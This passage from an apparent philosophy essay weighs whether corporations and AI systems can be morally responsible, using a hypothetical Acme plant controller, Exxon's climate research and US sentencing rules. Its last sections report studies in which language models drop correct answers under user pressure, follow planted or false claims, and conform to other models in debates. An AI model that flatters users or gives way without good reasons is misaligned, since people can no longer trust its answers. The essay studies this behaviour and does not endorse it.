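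His reply depends on where we draw the boundary of the mechanism, as with the drug addict. If the mechanism is the staff applying the procedure, it responds to contractors' interests. If it includes the executives who review the procedure every year, it also responds to turnover, and perhaps to little else. The wider description seems right if the executives actually hold this review, because the review is then part of deciding how the company treats its contractors. If the procedure has become so routine that nobody would think of dropping it, the narrower description seems right.

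The difference affects how other people should treat a company. In another of Rozeboom's examples, a campaigner asks the companies that once dumped waste in a city's river to share the cost of dredging it. All refuse except Papyrus, a paper manufacturer, which pays for everything. If Papyrus only wanted to improve its local reputation, the campaigner may still feel some gratitude but should be wary of relying on the company in future. If it acted out of concern for the residents, she can trust it more freely. Part of the reason is surely that a company concerned only with its reputation can't be expected to help when nobody would notice.

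### What Exxon knew

In 2015, journalists discovered internal memos indicating that the oil company Exxon had known since the late 1970s that its products could lead to global warming with "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (*Science*, 2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes evaluated all the available projections that the company's scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003.

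According to CNN's *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*, Supran and colleagues narrowed more than 100 reports down to 12 documents that contained climate projections, then compared the projections with the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, and they were at least as skillful as those of independent academic and government models. The average projected warming was around 0.2 °C per decade. Exxon's scientists also correctly rejected the prospect of an ice age and accurately predicted when human-caused warming would first be detectable.

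*New study puts a number on what 'Exxon knew' decades ago* (2023) separates the projections Exxon's scientists modeled themselves from those they reproduced from other sources. This distinction hardly matters for what the company knew, since a company can learn from outsiders.

Exxon's public statements were very different. In the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, the lead researcher, accuses the company of overstating how uncertain the science was, attacking climate models, spreading a myth of global cooling, and pretending not to know when, or whether, human-caused warming would become measurable.

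ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. Its spokesman said in response to the study that people who talk about how "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions, and the company has complained that critics recast its internal policy debates as a disinformation campaign. In its defense, the study measures accuracy in hindsight, and a forecast that turned out to be right may have seemed doubtful in 1980. But this would justify telling the public how uncertain the company's scientists were, not exaggerating their uncertainty.

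Exxon's scientists were receptive to the evidence about the climate. They were doing the company's research and recording the results in its documents, so the case that Exxon knew about the warming is much stronger than the case that Acme knew what the night-shift worker kept to herself. But a company can know that its products will warm the planet without treating this as a moral reason against anything it does.

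Exxon's public statements don't settle whether it responded to moral reasons. A company might dispute a finding only because it can predict what regulators and customers would do if they believed it, just as a swindler can predict his victims' anger without caring about the harm. Meeting minutes would be better evidence if they showed that people with a say in the company's plans treated the damage itself as a reason against those plans. If managers weighed the damage but chose profit, Exxon was receptive to a moral reason but failed to react to it.

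Alternatively, the research may never have reached the people who wrote the public statements. The failure would then lie between departments, as it did with Acme's missing containment tank. This is hard to believe when the contradiction lasted for decades. Even if it is true, the company may be to blame for not connecting the two departments.

Whether Exxon could have acted otherwise on the same knowledge depends partly on which action we mean. Giving up oil would have meant giving up its main business, and it is hard to say what, short of ruin, would have moved it to do so. Describing the science accurately would have been a much smaller sacrifice. The company already did this in part, since its scientists published some of the projections in peer-reviewed work.

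We can apply Haji's test to the public statements by keeping the reason for candor the same and changing the company's other beliefs. If its executives had believed that an honest account of the science would hardly affect sales, the company would probably have given one, although this is a guess about the executives. If the guess is right, the company's process could act on the reason it ignored, which is enough for blame on a reasons-responsiveness theory.

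*Do group agents have free will?* gives Exxon as an example of corporate wrongdoing and says that, intuitively, later changes in staff don't absolve the company. On List's account, Exxon had a real alternative if candor was possible given the company's own state at the time, even if its managers' particular opinions made the outcome inevitable. The peer-reviewed publications are some evidence that candor was possible in this sense.

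### Correction as evidence of fault

Because it is hard to reconstruct what a company recognized at the time of an offense, some theorists look at what it did afterwards. Peter French argued in 1984 that if a company doesn't change its ways after a harm, others may reasonably regard the harmful conduct as intentional. Brent Fisse had similarly proposed in 1983 that criminal courts could establish a corporation's fault from how it responded when someone pointed the fault out. He and John Braithwaite developed the idea in the 1993 book *Corporations, Crime and Accountability*. Under this approach, known as reactive corporate fault, a company is at fault if it learns of an offense committed on its behalf and unreasonably fails to correct it and prevent a repetition.

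Reactive fault fits well with reasons-responsiveness. Acme's first leak might have been due to excusable ignorance. Once the villagers have complained to the board, Acme can no longer plead ignorance, and anyone can see what it does next. But its later response is weaker evidence about the first leak. If a company had no safety review when the pipe burst but has an excellent one a year later, we would be judging one mechanism by the performance of another. French's inference is also unjustified in some cases, because a company may refuse to change for fear that changing would look like an admission in a lawsuit.

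In the United States, a company's response to its offense can greatly affect the size of its fine. Under Chapter Eight of the US Sentencing Guidelines, the court sets a base fine according to the offense and calculates a culpability score. The score starts at 5 points and rises for factors such as the involvement of senior managers or obstruction of justice. The court deducts 3 points if the company had an effective compliance and ethics program. It deducts 5 if the company promptly reported the offense before an investigation was imminent, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility. It deducts 2 if the company cooperated fully and accepted responsibility but did not report itself, and 1 if the company only accepted responsibility. The court then multiplies the base fine by a number chosen from a range that depends on the score.

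For a base fine of $10 million, and a company with no added points, the ranges are:

| What earned the company credit | Score | Multiple of base fine | Range of fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 1 to 2 | $10–20 million |
| Cooperating and accepting responsibility | 3 | 0.6 to 1.2 | $6–12 million |
| An effective compliance program | 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $4–8 million |
| Reporting itself, cooperating and accepting responsibility | 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $0.5–2 million |

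A company that cares only about money therefore has a strong reason to report itself and express regret if it thinks prosecutors might otherwise catch it. The larger the discount for doing so, the less we can infer about the company's moral receptivity from its report and its regret. But if employees continue to apply the program when no prosecutor would ever know, it gives the company something like the direct concern that Rozeboom describes.

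Caulfield and Laufer (2019), in *Corporate Moral Agency at the Convenience of Ethics and Law*, say that the US Supreme Court accepted corporate criminal liability in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909) out of regulatory necessity, without seriously considering whether a corporation is a moral agent. Federal law still holds a company vicariously liable for its employees' offenses, so its culture, cooperation and remorse are not elements of the crime. They matter only when prosecutors decide whether to bring charges and when judges pass sentence.

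At those stages, the company looks like an agent with a character of its own. Caulfield and Laufer count eight of the ten factors on the federal prosecutors' list as concerning the corporation apart from any guilty individual, including its past misconduct, its compliance program and its efforts to put things right. Prosecutors can pick the factors that justify what they already want to do, and defense lawyers sell their clients advice on every change of wording. Caulfield and Laufer call this a game and conclude that corporations are persons in criminal law only at the law's "discretionary convenience".

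Caulfield and Laufer leave open the possibility that corporations are moral agents. They would accept a criminal law based on corporate moral agency, or one that treated it as irrelevant, but not one that invokes it only when useful. They say business ethicists often do something similar, starting from the need to hold companies responsible and then looking for a theory that permits it. This criticism has less force against reasons-responsiveness theories, which set a standard that a company could fail to meet.

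Morrison and colleagues separate punishment from moral agency. We rebuke a dog to change its behavior, without assuming it understands our reasons, and they think corporate punishment is usually like this. It works by changing the incentives of the company's officers, so a company can't escape it by making itself incapable of moral agency. On this view, the culpability score is a set of incentives, and a court doesn't need to ask whether Acme repaired its pipe to protect the river. The villagers still need to ask, because Acme's motive affects what it will do when the inspector leaves.

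## Does the argument for corporations carry over to AI systems?

Hess argues that corporations are morally responsible because they have commitments that function as beliefs and goals, and because their decisions change when the reasons change. Neither feature seems to require a living body, so an AI system with both would seem to be morally responsible too.

Suppose Acme connects a language model to the software that runs its plant. This plant system reads incident reports, complaints and sensor data, and it can order repairs or shut down a production line. One night it receives a report of dead fish, shuts down the line and orders a new seal for the leaking pipe. A manager who did this because of the harm to the river would deserve some credit. Could the plant system deserve credit too, or blame if it had kept the line running?

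### Detection without a moral sensor

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, ask which of the usual conditions for responsibility an AI system could not meet even in principle. They make no predictions about actual systems. They take control to consist in reasons-responsiveness, as Fischer and Ravizza do, and divide it into the ability to detect the morally relevant features of a situation and the ability to respond appropriately to them.

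Their example is a drowning person calling for help. A suitable response would be to rescue her or raise the alarm, and existing systems can already do such things in some cases. A skeptic might say that a machine can't detect that she needs help because it has no detector for moral facts, but people have no such detector either. Just as people see apples by responding to colors and shades, they notice that a swimmer needs help because she is yelling and waving her arms, which a machine can also detect.

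On their account, a system detects a condition *S* only if it has an internal state *R* that is correlated with *S*:

P(*S* | *R*) ≠ P(*S*)

A system's state *R* carries information about *S* when the probability of *S* given *R* differs from the overall probability of *S*. If solvent leaks at Acme on 1 day in 100 overall, but on 60 of every 100 days when the plant system's alarm state is on, the alarm state carries information about leaks.

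A smoke alarm detects fire, but nobody considers it a candidate for praise. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller accept that a system might detect the same features as a person without being aware of them as reasons to act. So they answer the objection about special sensors, but they don't yet show that a machine could be receptive to moral reasons. They take up that question under the epistemic condition, which they regard as an aspect of control.

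To meet the epistemic condition, an agent must be aware of what she is doing, whether it is right or wrong, what its likely consequences are, and what else she could do. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think AI systems can readily be aware of consequences and alternatives, since systems that trade stocks already predict the results of buying and selling. On their view, awareness only requires that information be available for reasoning and for guiding what the system does, so a system can be aware without having experiences.

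They think moral verdicts are just as easy, since a system needs only a function that assigns a verdict, such as "wrong" or "permissible", to each combination of an action and its circumstances, and feedback can improve the function over time. This doesn't seem to be enough, since the swindler could also produce a list of correct verdicts. The plant system might likewise label every leak "wrong" and never shut down a line. For the harm to count as a reason in its decisions, the label would at least have to affect what the system does, in a way that varies sensibly with the size of the leak and the cost of a shutdown.

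Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller consider a related objection, based on McKenna's comparison of responsible conduct with speech. On this view, an agent's conduct has moral meaning only if she can understand how it affects her relationships with others. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller reply that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could already hold an intelligible conversation, so such systems might be able to take part in a moral one. But a person can talk fluently about friendship without caring about anyone, so fluency is weak evidence of the understanding McKenna had in mind.

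### Knowing that the action is one's own

The real obstacle, according to Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller, is that a responsible agent must be aware of an action as something that she herself is doing. In their example, Marta takes a substance that changes the color of an infected person's nose. She looks in the mirror, misses the change because of the light, and sets off for the cinema. A neighbor shouts that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. Marta believes this but doesn't realize that she is the Marta in question. She knows that going out while infected is wrong and that Marta is doing it, but she can't be blamed, because she doesn't know that she herself is doing it.

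No amount of ordinary information would tell an AI system which thing in the world it is. In an example adapted from the philosopher David Lewis, two robots share a room. One names aloud what is happening and the other only beeps. Both know every fact about the room that someone could write in a book, including which robot is beeping, but neither can work out from these facts which robot it is.

Some philosophers explain this first-person awareness in terms of conscious experience, and if they are right, nobody can yet say whether an AI system could have it. Others, including Sebastián, try to explain it without consciousness. He traces its basic form to the way living things maintain themselves, and he and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do that. They leave the question open because the answer depends on a theory that nobody has yet worked out. They also mention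 philosophers who deny that first-person representation is special at all. If those philosophers are right, the main reason for resisting the idea that AI systems can be morally responsible disappears.

A company seems to meet this requirement with its members' help. When B-Corp accused Acme of polluting the river, Acme's staff knew the accusation was about their employer, and Acme investigated its own production line.

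The plant system has no staff to make the connection. If it reads a log entry recording that the plant system opened valve 7 at 2:10 a.m., it may produce a sentence beginning with "I". This is weak evidence that it has made the connection, because it learned to continue text in which people use that word constantly. It would be better evidence if the system closed the valve, checked its other actions from that night and stopped opening valves in similar conditions, because it would then be using the entry as a record of its own conduct. Someone who thinks a mental state is defined by its role might say that first-person awareness is nothing more than this. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller would require more, at least if the connection were only a name or tag that the system attached to itself.

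### The argument from parity

Philosophers who work on corporations have noticed how close the two cases are. In a 2021 article, "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence", List argued that organized groups and sophisticated AI systems are both agents distinct from individual human beings, and that both can pursue goals with some independence and make a difference to the social world. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis, develops the comparison. Put in terms of reasons-responsiveness, the argument is:

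1. A corporation can be responsible because of how it works: its commitments produce its actions, and they respond to reasons, some of them moral.
2. What an agent is made of doesn't matter, except insofar as it affects how the agent works.
3. An AI system could work in the relevant way.
4. An AI system that did so would therefore be responsible too.

An AI system may meet some of the requirements more easily than a company. Hess argued that companies have representations on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account. In Dretske's example, a wolf tracking a crippled caribou combines what it sees, hears and smells into an internal state that stands for "easy prey" and guides the chase. Acme similarly combines reports from several departments into a position about the river. Gudmunsen points out that it is easier to say where this happens in an AI system than in a company, because the relevant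 processes are in the system's memory and circuits rather than spread over many offices and people.

Some theories of mind make it harder to attribute mental states to AI systems. According to one, what a state represents depends on the function that evolution gave it, and AI systems have no evolutionary history. Gudmunsen suggests that the history of their design might play the same role. If it can't, companies appear to have the same problem, since natural selection didn't produce their policies either.

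The human case also gives some support to the claim that material doesn't matter. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Daniel Dennett's remark that a person is an assemblage of about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. If such parts can make up an agent with free will, then being made of mechanical parts doesn't by itself prevent a computer from having it. List applies to AI the conditions he uses for people and firms, and asks whether the best explanation of what a system does includes them. If the best explanation of the shutdown is that the plant system aimed to prevent leaks, could have kept the line running, and stopped it because of that aim, the plant system has free will in his sense. He doesn't claim that any current system qualifies.

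Parity can also be used to argue in the other direction. Someone who finds it absurd to blame the plant system could conclude that it was a mistake to blame Acme. *Guilty Artificial Minds (2021)* reports a similar worry about rights from Migle Laukyte, who argues that the law gave corporations rights meant for individual human beings, and that giving the same rights to artificial agents would repeat the mistake. Velasquez would presumably make the same argument about responsibility. Which way the argument should go depends on whether companies and AI systems work in the same way, and there is one obvious difference between them.

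### What the members supply

Gudmunsen imagines a union, United Employees, that also protects workers who don't belong to it, because there is no moral difference between the two groups and protecting only members would be wrong. The union can respond to this reason because some of its members feel its force and persuade the others. A union of psychopaths could not respond in the same way. Gudmunsen compares AI systems to the union of psychopaths in this respect, because they have no human members. He reports that Collins, in a 2023 paper, concludes from this difference that groups can be responsible and AI systems can't.

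Defenders of corporate responsibility face a dilemma. If Acme qualifies as a responsible agent only because its members understand moral reasons, its status doesn't carry over to AI systems, and anyone who thinks an AI system is responsible needs a separate argument. But if Acme can be responsible for harms that none of its members saw coming, such as the poisoned wells, then an AI system can't be ruled out as responsible just because nobody inside it understands what it is doing.

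The second half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks because it conflates failing to notice a reason with being unable to understand reasons of that kind. Nobody at Acme foresaw the leak, but everyone there knew why poisoned wells are bad. The case shows that a company can be responsible without anyone having noticed a particular reason, but not that a company could be responsible if nobody in it could understand such reasons. The company of swindlers is closer to that situation, and it could not respond to harms that its rules didn't mention.

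Nobody inside the plant system saw this particular danger, but that doesn't rule out moral responsibility, because the same is true of Acme. A stronger objection is that nothing inside the system could recognize such dangers. Corporations don't give us a reason to dismiss this objection, because every existing company has members who can recognize moral reasons. To qualify as morally responsible, the plant system would have to recognize moral reasons itself, as Acme's members do for Acme.

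Gudmunsen agrees that AI systems can't borrow moral understanding from members, but he sees nothing in principle to stop them from having an equivalent capacity of their own. He imagines a Moral Decision Machine, whose designers build a database from hundreds of years of human moral decisions, with the facts of each situation recorded in great detail. When the machine faces a choice, it searches for a past situation that is identical in every relevant respect and does what the person did.

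In a hostage crisis, the machine would behave much like a human negotiator. If the situation changed, it would search again and might switch from cautious to aggressive negotiating tactics. Gudmunsen replies that most negotiators would respond to roughly the same reasons, so the machine might seem erratic but not morally incompetent. He thinks it responds adequately to moral reasons even if it cannot identify or understand them.

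If that is right, receptivity requires only that an agent's conduct depend on the right facts. If recognizing a reason means treating the harm as something that counts, the machine does not recognize any reasons. It reproduces the judgments of the people in the database, who did recognize them. It is then a much better equipped version of the swindlers' Acme, which also relied on the judgment of people who were no longer there. Gudmunsen himself argues that the machine is not responsible, since it always defers to human moral judgment.

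Unlike the machine and the swindlers' rulebook, a language model doesn't look up stored cases or apply a list of harms that someone wrote in advance. The plant system might well connect villagers' complaints of headaches with a recent change of solvent, and stop the line, without any rule about headaches. Whether it would do this reliably is an empirical question.

The system in the example must also act by itself. If a manager at Acme reviews everything the plant system does, her understanding is part of the process, and the obvious candidate for praise or blame is Acme. The plant system is then part of the company, as an employee is, and we can't tell from Acme's conduct what the system contributes to the company's grasp of moral reasons.

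### How much responsiveness do the papers show?

Several authors think that language models already respond to reasons. They use the phrase in different senses, and most of these are weaker than Fischer and Ravizza's.

Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, tested four language models from OpenAI and Anthropic on variations of a trolley problem in which a self-driving car must sacrifice either its one passenger or two pedestrians. Each model scored both outcomes from −100 to +100 and chose between them. Porter then told the model that the passenger was its mother, and added pedestrians to see how many it would take for the model to sacrifice her. Next, Porter introduced friends who watched and judged the decision. Finally, Porter asked the model to review all its answers for inconsistencies and revise its principles if it saw fit. Porter concludes that the models can deliberate rationally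 and adjust their choices, and that they have features of moral agency.

Porter defines reason-responsiveness as the ability to adjust decisions in response to new information or to inconsistencies that the system recognizes. The hypothesis would have failed if the models' decisions had never changed. This test is too easy, since a thermostat also adjusts to new information, and a spreadsheet that multiplies the number of pedestrians by a fixed value would sacrifice the mother once there were enough pedestrians. The definition also counts changing a decision because disapproving friends are watching as a response to a reason, although being watched has no bearing on who should die.

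Porter's procedure could support a better test than the definition does. The moderate standard requires an intelligible pattern, and adding pedestrians one by one is a good way to look for one. A model that would sacrifice its mother for five pedestrians but not for six would be like the Matilda who would stop dancing for exactly $1,000 and no other sum. An orderly pattern would be some evidence of receptivity, but the experiment could reveal little about reactivity because the models were only describing what they would do in a hypothetical situation.

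Frank Martela went further in 2025, arguing, according to List, that agents built on language models meet List's three conditions and so have "functional free will". List agrees with the general approach but dislikes Martela's distinction between functional and physical free will, because it might suggest that the functional kind is inferior. For List, free will belongs only to agents, so there is no physical version for machines to lack. But none of the three conditions mentions moral reasons, so an agent built on a language model could meet all of them and still fail Fischer and Ravizza's test, as the chimpanzee does.

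Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, comes closest to Fischer and Ravizza's terms. She holds that weak reasons-responsiveness is enough for an agent, and that current language models arguably show some responsiveness. Their developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. When a user asks for an opinion of a friend's mediocre novel, no fixed rule determines how frank to be, so a model has to weigh the considerations in context.

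Fischer and Ravizza found the weak standard too easy to satisfy, since even the woman moved only by a Yankees cap meets it. Sekatskaya is mainly asking what makes something an agent, and a low threshold may be reasonable for that purpose. She requires more of a fully free agent, including goals of its own, the ability to start acting without a prompt, and a personality that persists over time, and she places current models partway along a spectrum. Her conclusion about weak responsiveness doesn't show that a language model is a fit target of blame.

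Sekatskaya's example is more promising than her standard. Suppose that, across many such cases, a model softened its criticism when the friend wrote novels as a hobby and was blunter when he was about to spend his savings on publishing one. Its answers would then show an understandable pattern of sensitivity to a person's interests, as the moderate standard requires for receptivity. Sekatskaya then asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons couldn't respond to its own. Part of the answer may be that tracking what a user wants is different from caring whether he is ruined, as the swindler example shows.

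To be responsible, even a model that recognized moral reasons would need some way to act on them. One of List and Pettit's conditions for holding a group responsible is control over the choice. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, allows that a language model might represent complex moral judgments but argues that it usually lacks this control. A model that writes that one policy is better than another has not put either into effect. It controls only its text, so it could be responsible at most for particular pieces of writing, not for wider patterns of harm.

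This was a fair description of a chatbot, but not of the plant system, which can shut down a production line. Once developers connect a model to software that sends messages, moves money or runs machinery, its outputs are also actions. How much the model can control depends on which connections its developers make.

### Sampling and choosing

Some critics think that no such connection would help, because of the way that language models produce their outputs. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that these systems don't choose anything. A language model calculates the probabilities of possible next words from scores, and usually draws a word at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how much chance is involved. To simplify, suppose that the plant system has to choose between only two words, "stop" and "continue", with scores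 *s* and *c*. Then

P(stop) = e^(*s*/*T*) / (e^(*s*/*T*) + e^(*c*/*T*))

If *s* is 2 and *c* is 1, the system stops the line 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability that it picks the word with the higher score approaches 100%.

Keshet says that a random draw of this kind adds only unpredictability and doesn't make the system the author of the result, though the draw may look like a choice between alternatives. He says the same of newer "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps or generate several candidate answers before settling on one. They pick the answer that is most frequent or most consistent, or that scores best by some outside measure, and he denies that this amounts to weighing reasons.

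Keshet's full argument goes beyond randomness. He says responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does, which in turn requires that the agent's states mean something to the agent itself and that it can take its actions as its own. A thermometer's reading of 22 °C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is broken rather than mistaken. Keshet thinks the outputs of language models are similar, because the models learn statistical relations among words and their words get their meaning from us.

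A compatibilist can accept that randomness isn't choice and look instead at what determines the scores. Suppose that *s* rises from 2 to 5 when the report adds that solvent has reached a school's well. At a temperature of 1, the probability of stopping the line rises from 73% to 98%. If the fish turn out to have died in a frozen pond miles away, *s* falls to −2 and the probability drops to about 5%. The random draw comes after a process that already responds to the facts, and at a temperature of zero there is no draw.

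Chance complicates blame. The plant system has a 73% chance of stopping the line for this kind of leak, so it will sometimes let a leak continue even though nothing about the leak or the system is different from the times when it stops the line. It is hard to see how anyone could blame the system for that chance outcome. But its tendency to let such leaks continue 27% of the time is a feature of the system, and if the system can be blamed at all, it makes more sense to blame it for that tendency.

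Keshet replies that his view is compatible with Fischer and Ravizza's, and that language models fail their test anyway because statistical correlations, not reasons, govern what the models do. But a system governed by statistical correlations could still respond to reasons, as people do, even though electrical and chemical events govern their neurons. Sekatskaya makes a related point when she distinguishes the task developers train a model on from how the model comes to perform it. A system trained only to predict human text may form internal states that work like our concepts of honesty and risk, if that is the best way to predict the text. She cites research that found such states in language models and found that they affect the output.

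Keshet's requirement that an agent's states mean something to the agent is harder to answer, but it is also a problem for corporations. Acme's position that steel additives will sell is recorded in files, and it isn't clear that it means anything to Acme apart from what it means to Acme's members. Yet Keshet concludes that responsibility for AI systems stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. If he counts institutions as responsible in their own right, he needs to explain how they meet his requirement. The natural explanation is that their members supply the meaning, which leads back to the first half of the dilemma. Anyone who rejects that explanation would have to drop either the requirement or the claim that institutions are responsible in their own right.

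Keshet agrees with Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller about where the difficulty lies in taking actions as one's own, but he is much more certain about the answer. He argues that each output of a language model comes from a computation that involves no self-reference or ownership. His claim isn't obvious from the architecture, because a model receives its own earlier words as input when it produces the next one, and the plant system could receive a record of everything it has done. But receiving this input doesn't necessarily mean that a system treats those words or actions as its own.

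Keshet's best evidence is about behavior. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. People are inconsistent too, and nobody excuses them for it. But if the plant system, given the same report of dead fish, would defend a shutdown to a cautious manager and defend keeping the line open to an impatient one, then its answers would depend on the manager's temperament rather than the harm to the river. The interviewer whom Fischer and Ravizza imagine would find a pattern in those answers, but not the pattern expected of an agent that recognized the harm.

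## How do language models react to moral argument and correction?

Suppose a manager tells Acme's plant system that it was wrong to shut down the line over some dead fish. If the system responds to moral reasons, its answer should depend on the reasons she gives. If she says that a hospital is waiting for a drug made on that line, the system should take this seriously. It shouldn't give way merely because she is annoyed, and its verdict shouldn't depend on whether she asks "Should you have stopped the line?" or "Should you have kept it running?"

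Researchers have run many experiments of these kinds on language models since 2024. The models often change their verdicts, but the experiments have found much clearer effects from who is speaking, how far the rival view is from the model's own, and how the question is worded than from how good the argument is. Most of the experiments ask only for a verdict, so they mainly bear on receptivity. A few also have the model act, so they bear on reactivity too.

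### Arguing with a model

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise in order to prevent serious harm to others. Each model answered on a scale from 1 (strong preference for one option) to 7 (strong preference for the other). Wang and Koch then showed the model the dilemma again, with its own answer and an argument for a different point on the scale, and measured how the probabilities of the seven answers changed.

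The models moved proportionally further when the argument was for a position close to their original answer. The average answer moved 30% to 50% of the way to a position up to two points away, but only 7% to 24% of the way to a position four or more points away. In 157 trials at these longer distances, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted the position argued for.

The distance effect is unlikely to arise because arguments for distant positions are worse. Wang and Koch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate all 546 arguments for persuasiveness, clarity and fit with the position they defended. Taking these ratings into account changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3% to 19%. This check doesn't measure how much a better argument moves a model.

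People are also wary of arguments for conclusions far from their own, sometimes rightly, but distance alone isn't a reason against a view. If the plant system shared this wariness and had wrongly concluded that a serious leak was trivial, it would discount the argument that could correct it, because the correct view would be far from its own.

Wang and Koch also told each model that a position it had not preferred was its own previous answer, the user's answer, or another AI's answer. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, adopted the position 91% of the time when told it was its own, 44% when told it was the user's, and 17% when told it was another AI's. The five newer models in the study adopted a supposed previous answer much less often, in 12% to 42% of cases. Once a model had adopted a planted position, Wang and Koch argued for its original view. Seven of the eight models kept the planted position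 26% to 47% of the time, and the eighth, Qwen-2.5, kept it 86% of the time.

*Who Flips?* (2026) reports that seven frontier models differed greatly in how often counterarguments made them abandon correct answers, even when they started out about equally accurate. How often this happened depended more on which model was being challenged than on which model was arguing against it. If argument quality mattered most, we might expect the choice of arguer to make more difference, although the models may all have argued about equally well.

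*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which two models debated a question, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. After a debate, GPT-5 had changed its stated view in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. These figures combine two quite different events, being talked into granting a dangerous request and changing one's mind about a moral dilemma.

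Geng and colleagues also compared persuasion techniques, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to varying the kind of reason offered. "Information" supplies facts, and "elite cues" appeal to the views of prominent people. GPT-5 changed its stated view 72.7% of the time in response to information and 64.4% in response to elite cues. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 27.2% and 15.1% of the time, a proportionally larger difference, though it changed its view slightly more often in response to appeals to empathy (29.3%) than to information. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, changed its view between 22.8% and 24.4% of the time across all techniques. A model that responded mainly to the content of the reasons would presumably vary more than that.

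*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models' judgments about whether an argument should change someone's mind with records of which arguments had persuaded people, and finds only slight agreement. Models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to how closely the argument's topic matched the claim, and less weight to novelty and emotional engagement. Discounting emotion may be sensible in some disputes, but in moral ones an emotional appeal is often how people learn that someone is suffering.

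The best evidence that the strength of reasons matters comes from an older experiment in *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (Huang, Pi and Mougan, 2024). Eight models tried to argue one another out of their first choices in 100 scenarios where neither of two actions was clearly right. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, the most easily persuaded, changed their choices in almost half of the scenarios. When a strong persuader argued with Claude 3 Haiku about scenarios with a clear answer, the average change in Haiku's probability of choosing an action fell from 0.49 to 0.06.

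We would expect this from a model that recognizes moral reasons, because when one action is plainly wrong, the reasons against it are strong and the persuader has few good arguments. We would also expect it from a model that has seen many similar clear cases in its training text and assigns a very high probability to the usual answer. The test involved only one pair of models, both now old.

Newer models are harder to sway in some ways. Wang and Koch had each model discuss dilemmas with three copies of itself, and they assigned the copies' positions. When all three copies disagreed with the original, the less capable models lost confidence in their first answer in 91.5% of trials, and the more capable ones in 41.5%. The more capable models also kept their view when two copies disagreed and one agreed. But GPT-5's results show that a recent model can still be very easy to argue out of a position.

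Models from different companies also behave differently in groups. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) estimates how strongly models in a debate repeated their own earlier verdicts and followed those that others had just given. The odds that the GPT model would give a verdict were about nine times higher if another model had already given it in the same round. For Gemini they were about five times higher, and for Claude there was effectively no difference. The GPT model might well have judged the same dilemma differently if it had spoken first, even though the reasons were the same.

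### Disagreement without an argument

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user has given a good reason. To study it, researchers often have a user reject the model's answer without offering evidence. Changing the answer isn't always a change for the worse, since the first answer may have been wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) explains that SycEval, a widely used benchmark, therefore distinguishes "regressive" sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer for an incorrect one, from "progressive" sycophancy, in which it abandons an incorrect answer for a correct one, which is not clearly an error.

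The distinction helps in judging outcomes, but it doesn't show whether the model responded to a reason. A model that changes every answer when a user disapproves will correct all its mistakes and abandon all its correct answers. To count as responding to reasons, it would have to change its answers more readily when it has better grounds.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested how Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, respond to false claims. They used factual multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The claim came from the user, a neutral third party or an apparently credible source such as an expert. All the models sometimes followed the false claim. They did so much more often when it came from a credible source than when it came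 from the user, and more often still when the source's stated record of accuracy was higher. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

These models therefore respond to the apparent strength of evidence, at least about facts. They also don't seem to adjust their answers to please a particular reader. Shapira and colleagues told the models in some trials that the user would see the answer, and in others that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same influence either way.

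The models differed a great deal in how easily they changed their answers. Shapira and colleagues compared them on a mixture of questions, half of which the model had first got wrong and now heard the correct answer to:

| Model | Adopts the user's answer | Adopts a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Claude Opus 5 would look much better than Claude Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also accepted far fewer corrections from a textbook or an expert. It is stubborn with everyone, and Claude Sonnet 5 is agreeable with everyone. The gap between the two columns is a better measure of receptivity than either column alone, and it is not very large for either model.

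Simple attempts to make a model less sycophantic also seem to make it less responsive to good corrections. When Shapira and colleagues instructed models not to defer to users, the models also deferred less to reliable sources. In some open models, they found a tiny group of parameters that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. The models then gave way to users less often and kept most of their other abilities, but became worse at accepting reliable corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, and finds that yielding to unsupported pressure and revising an answer in response to real evidence depend on overlapping parts of the network.

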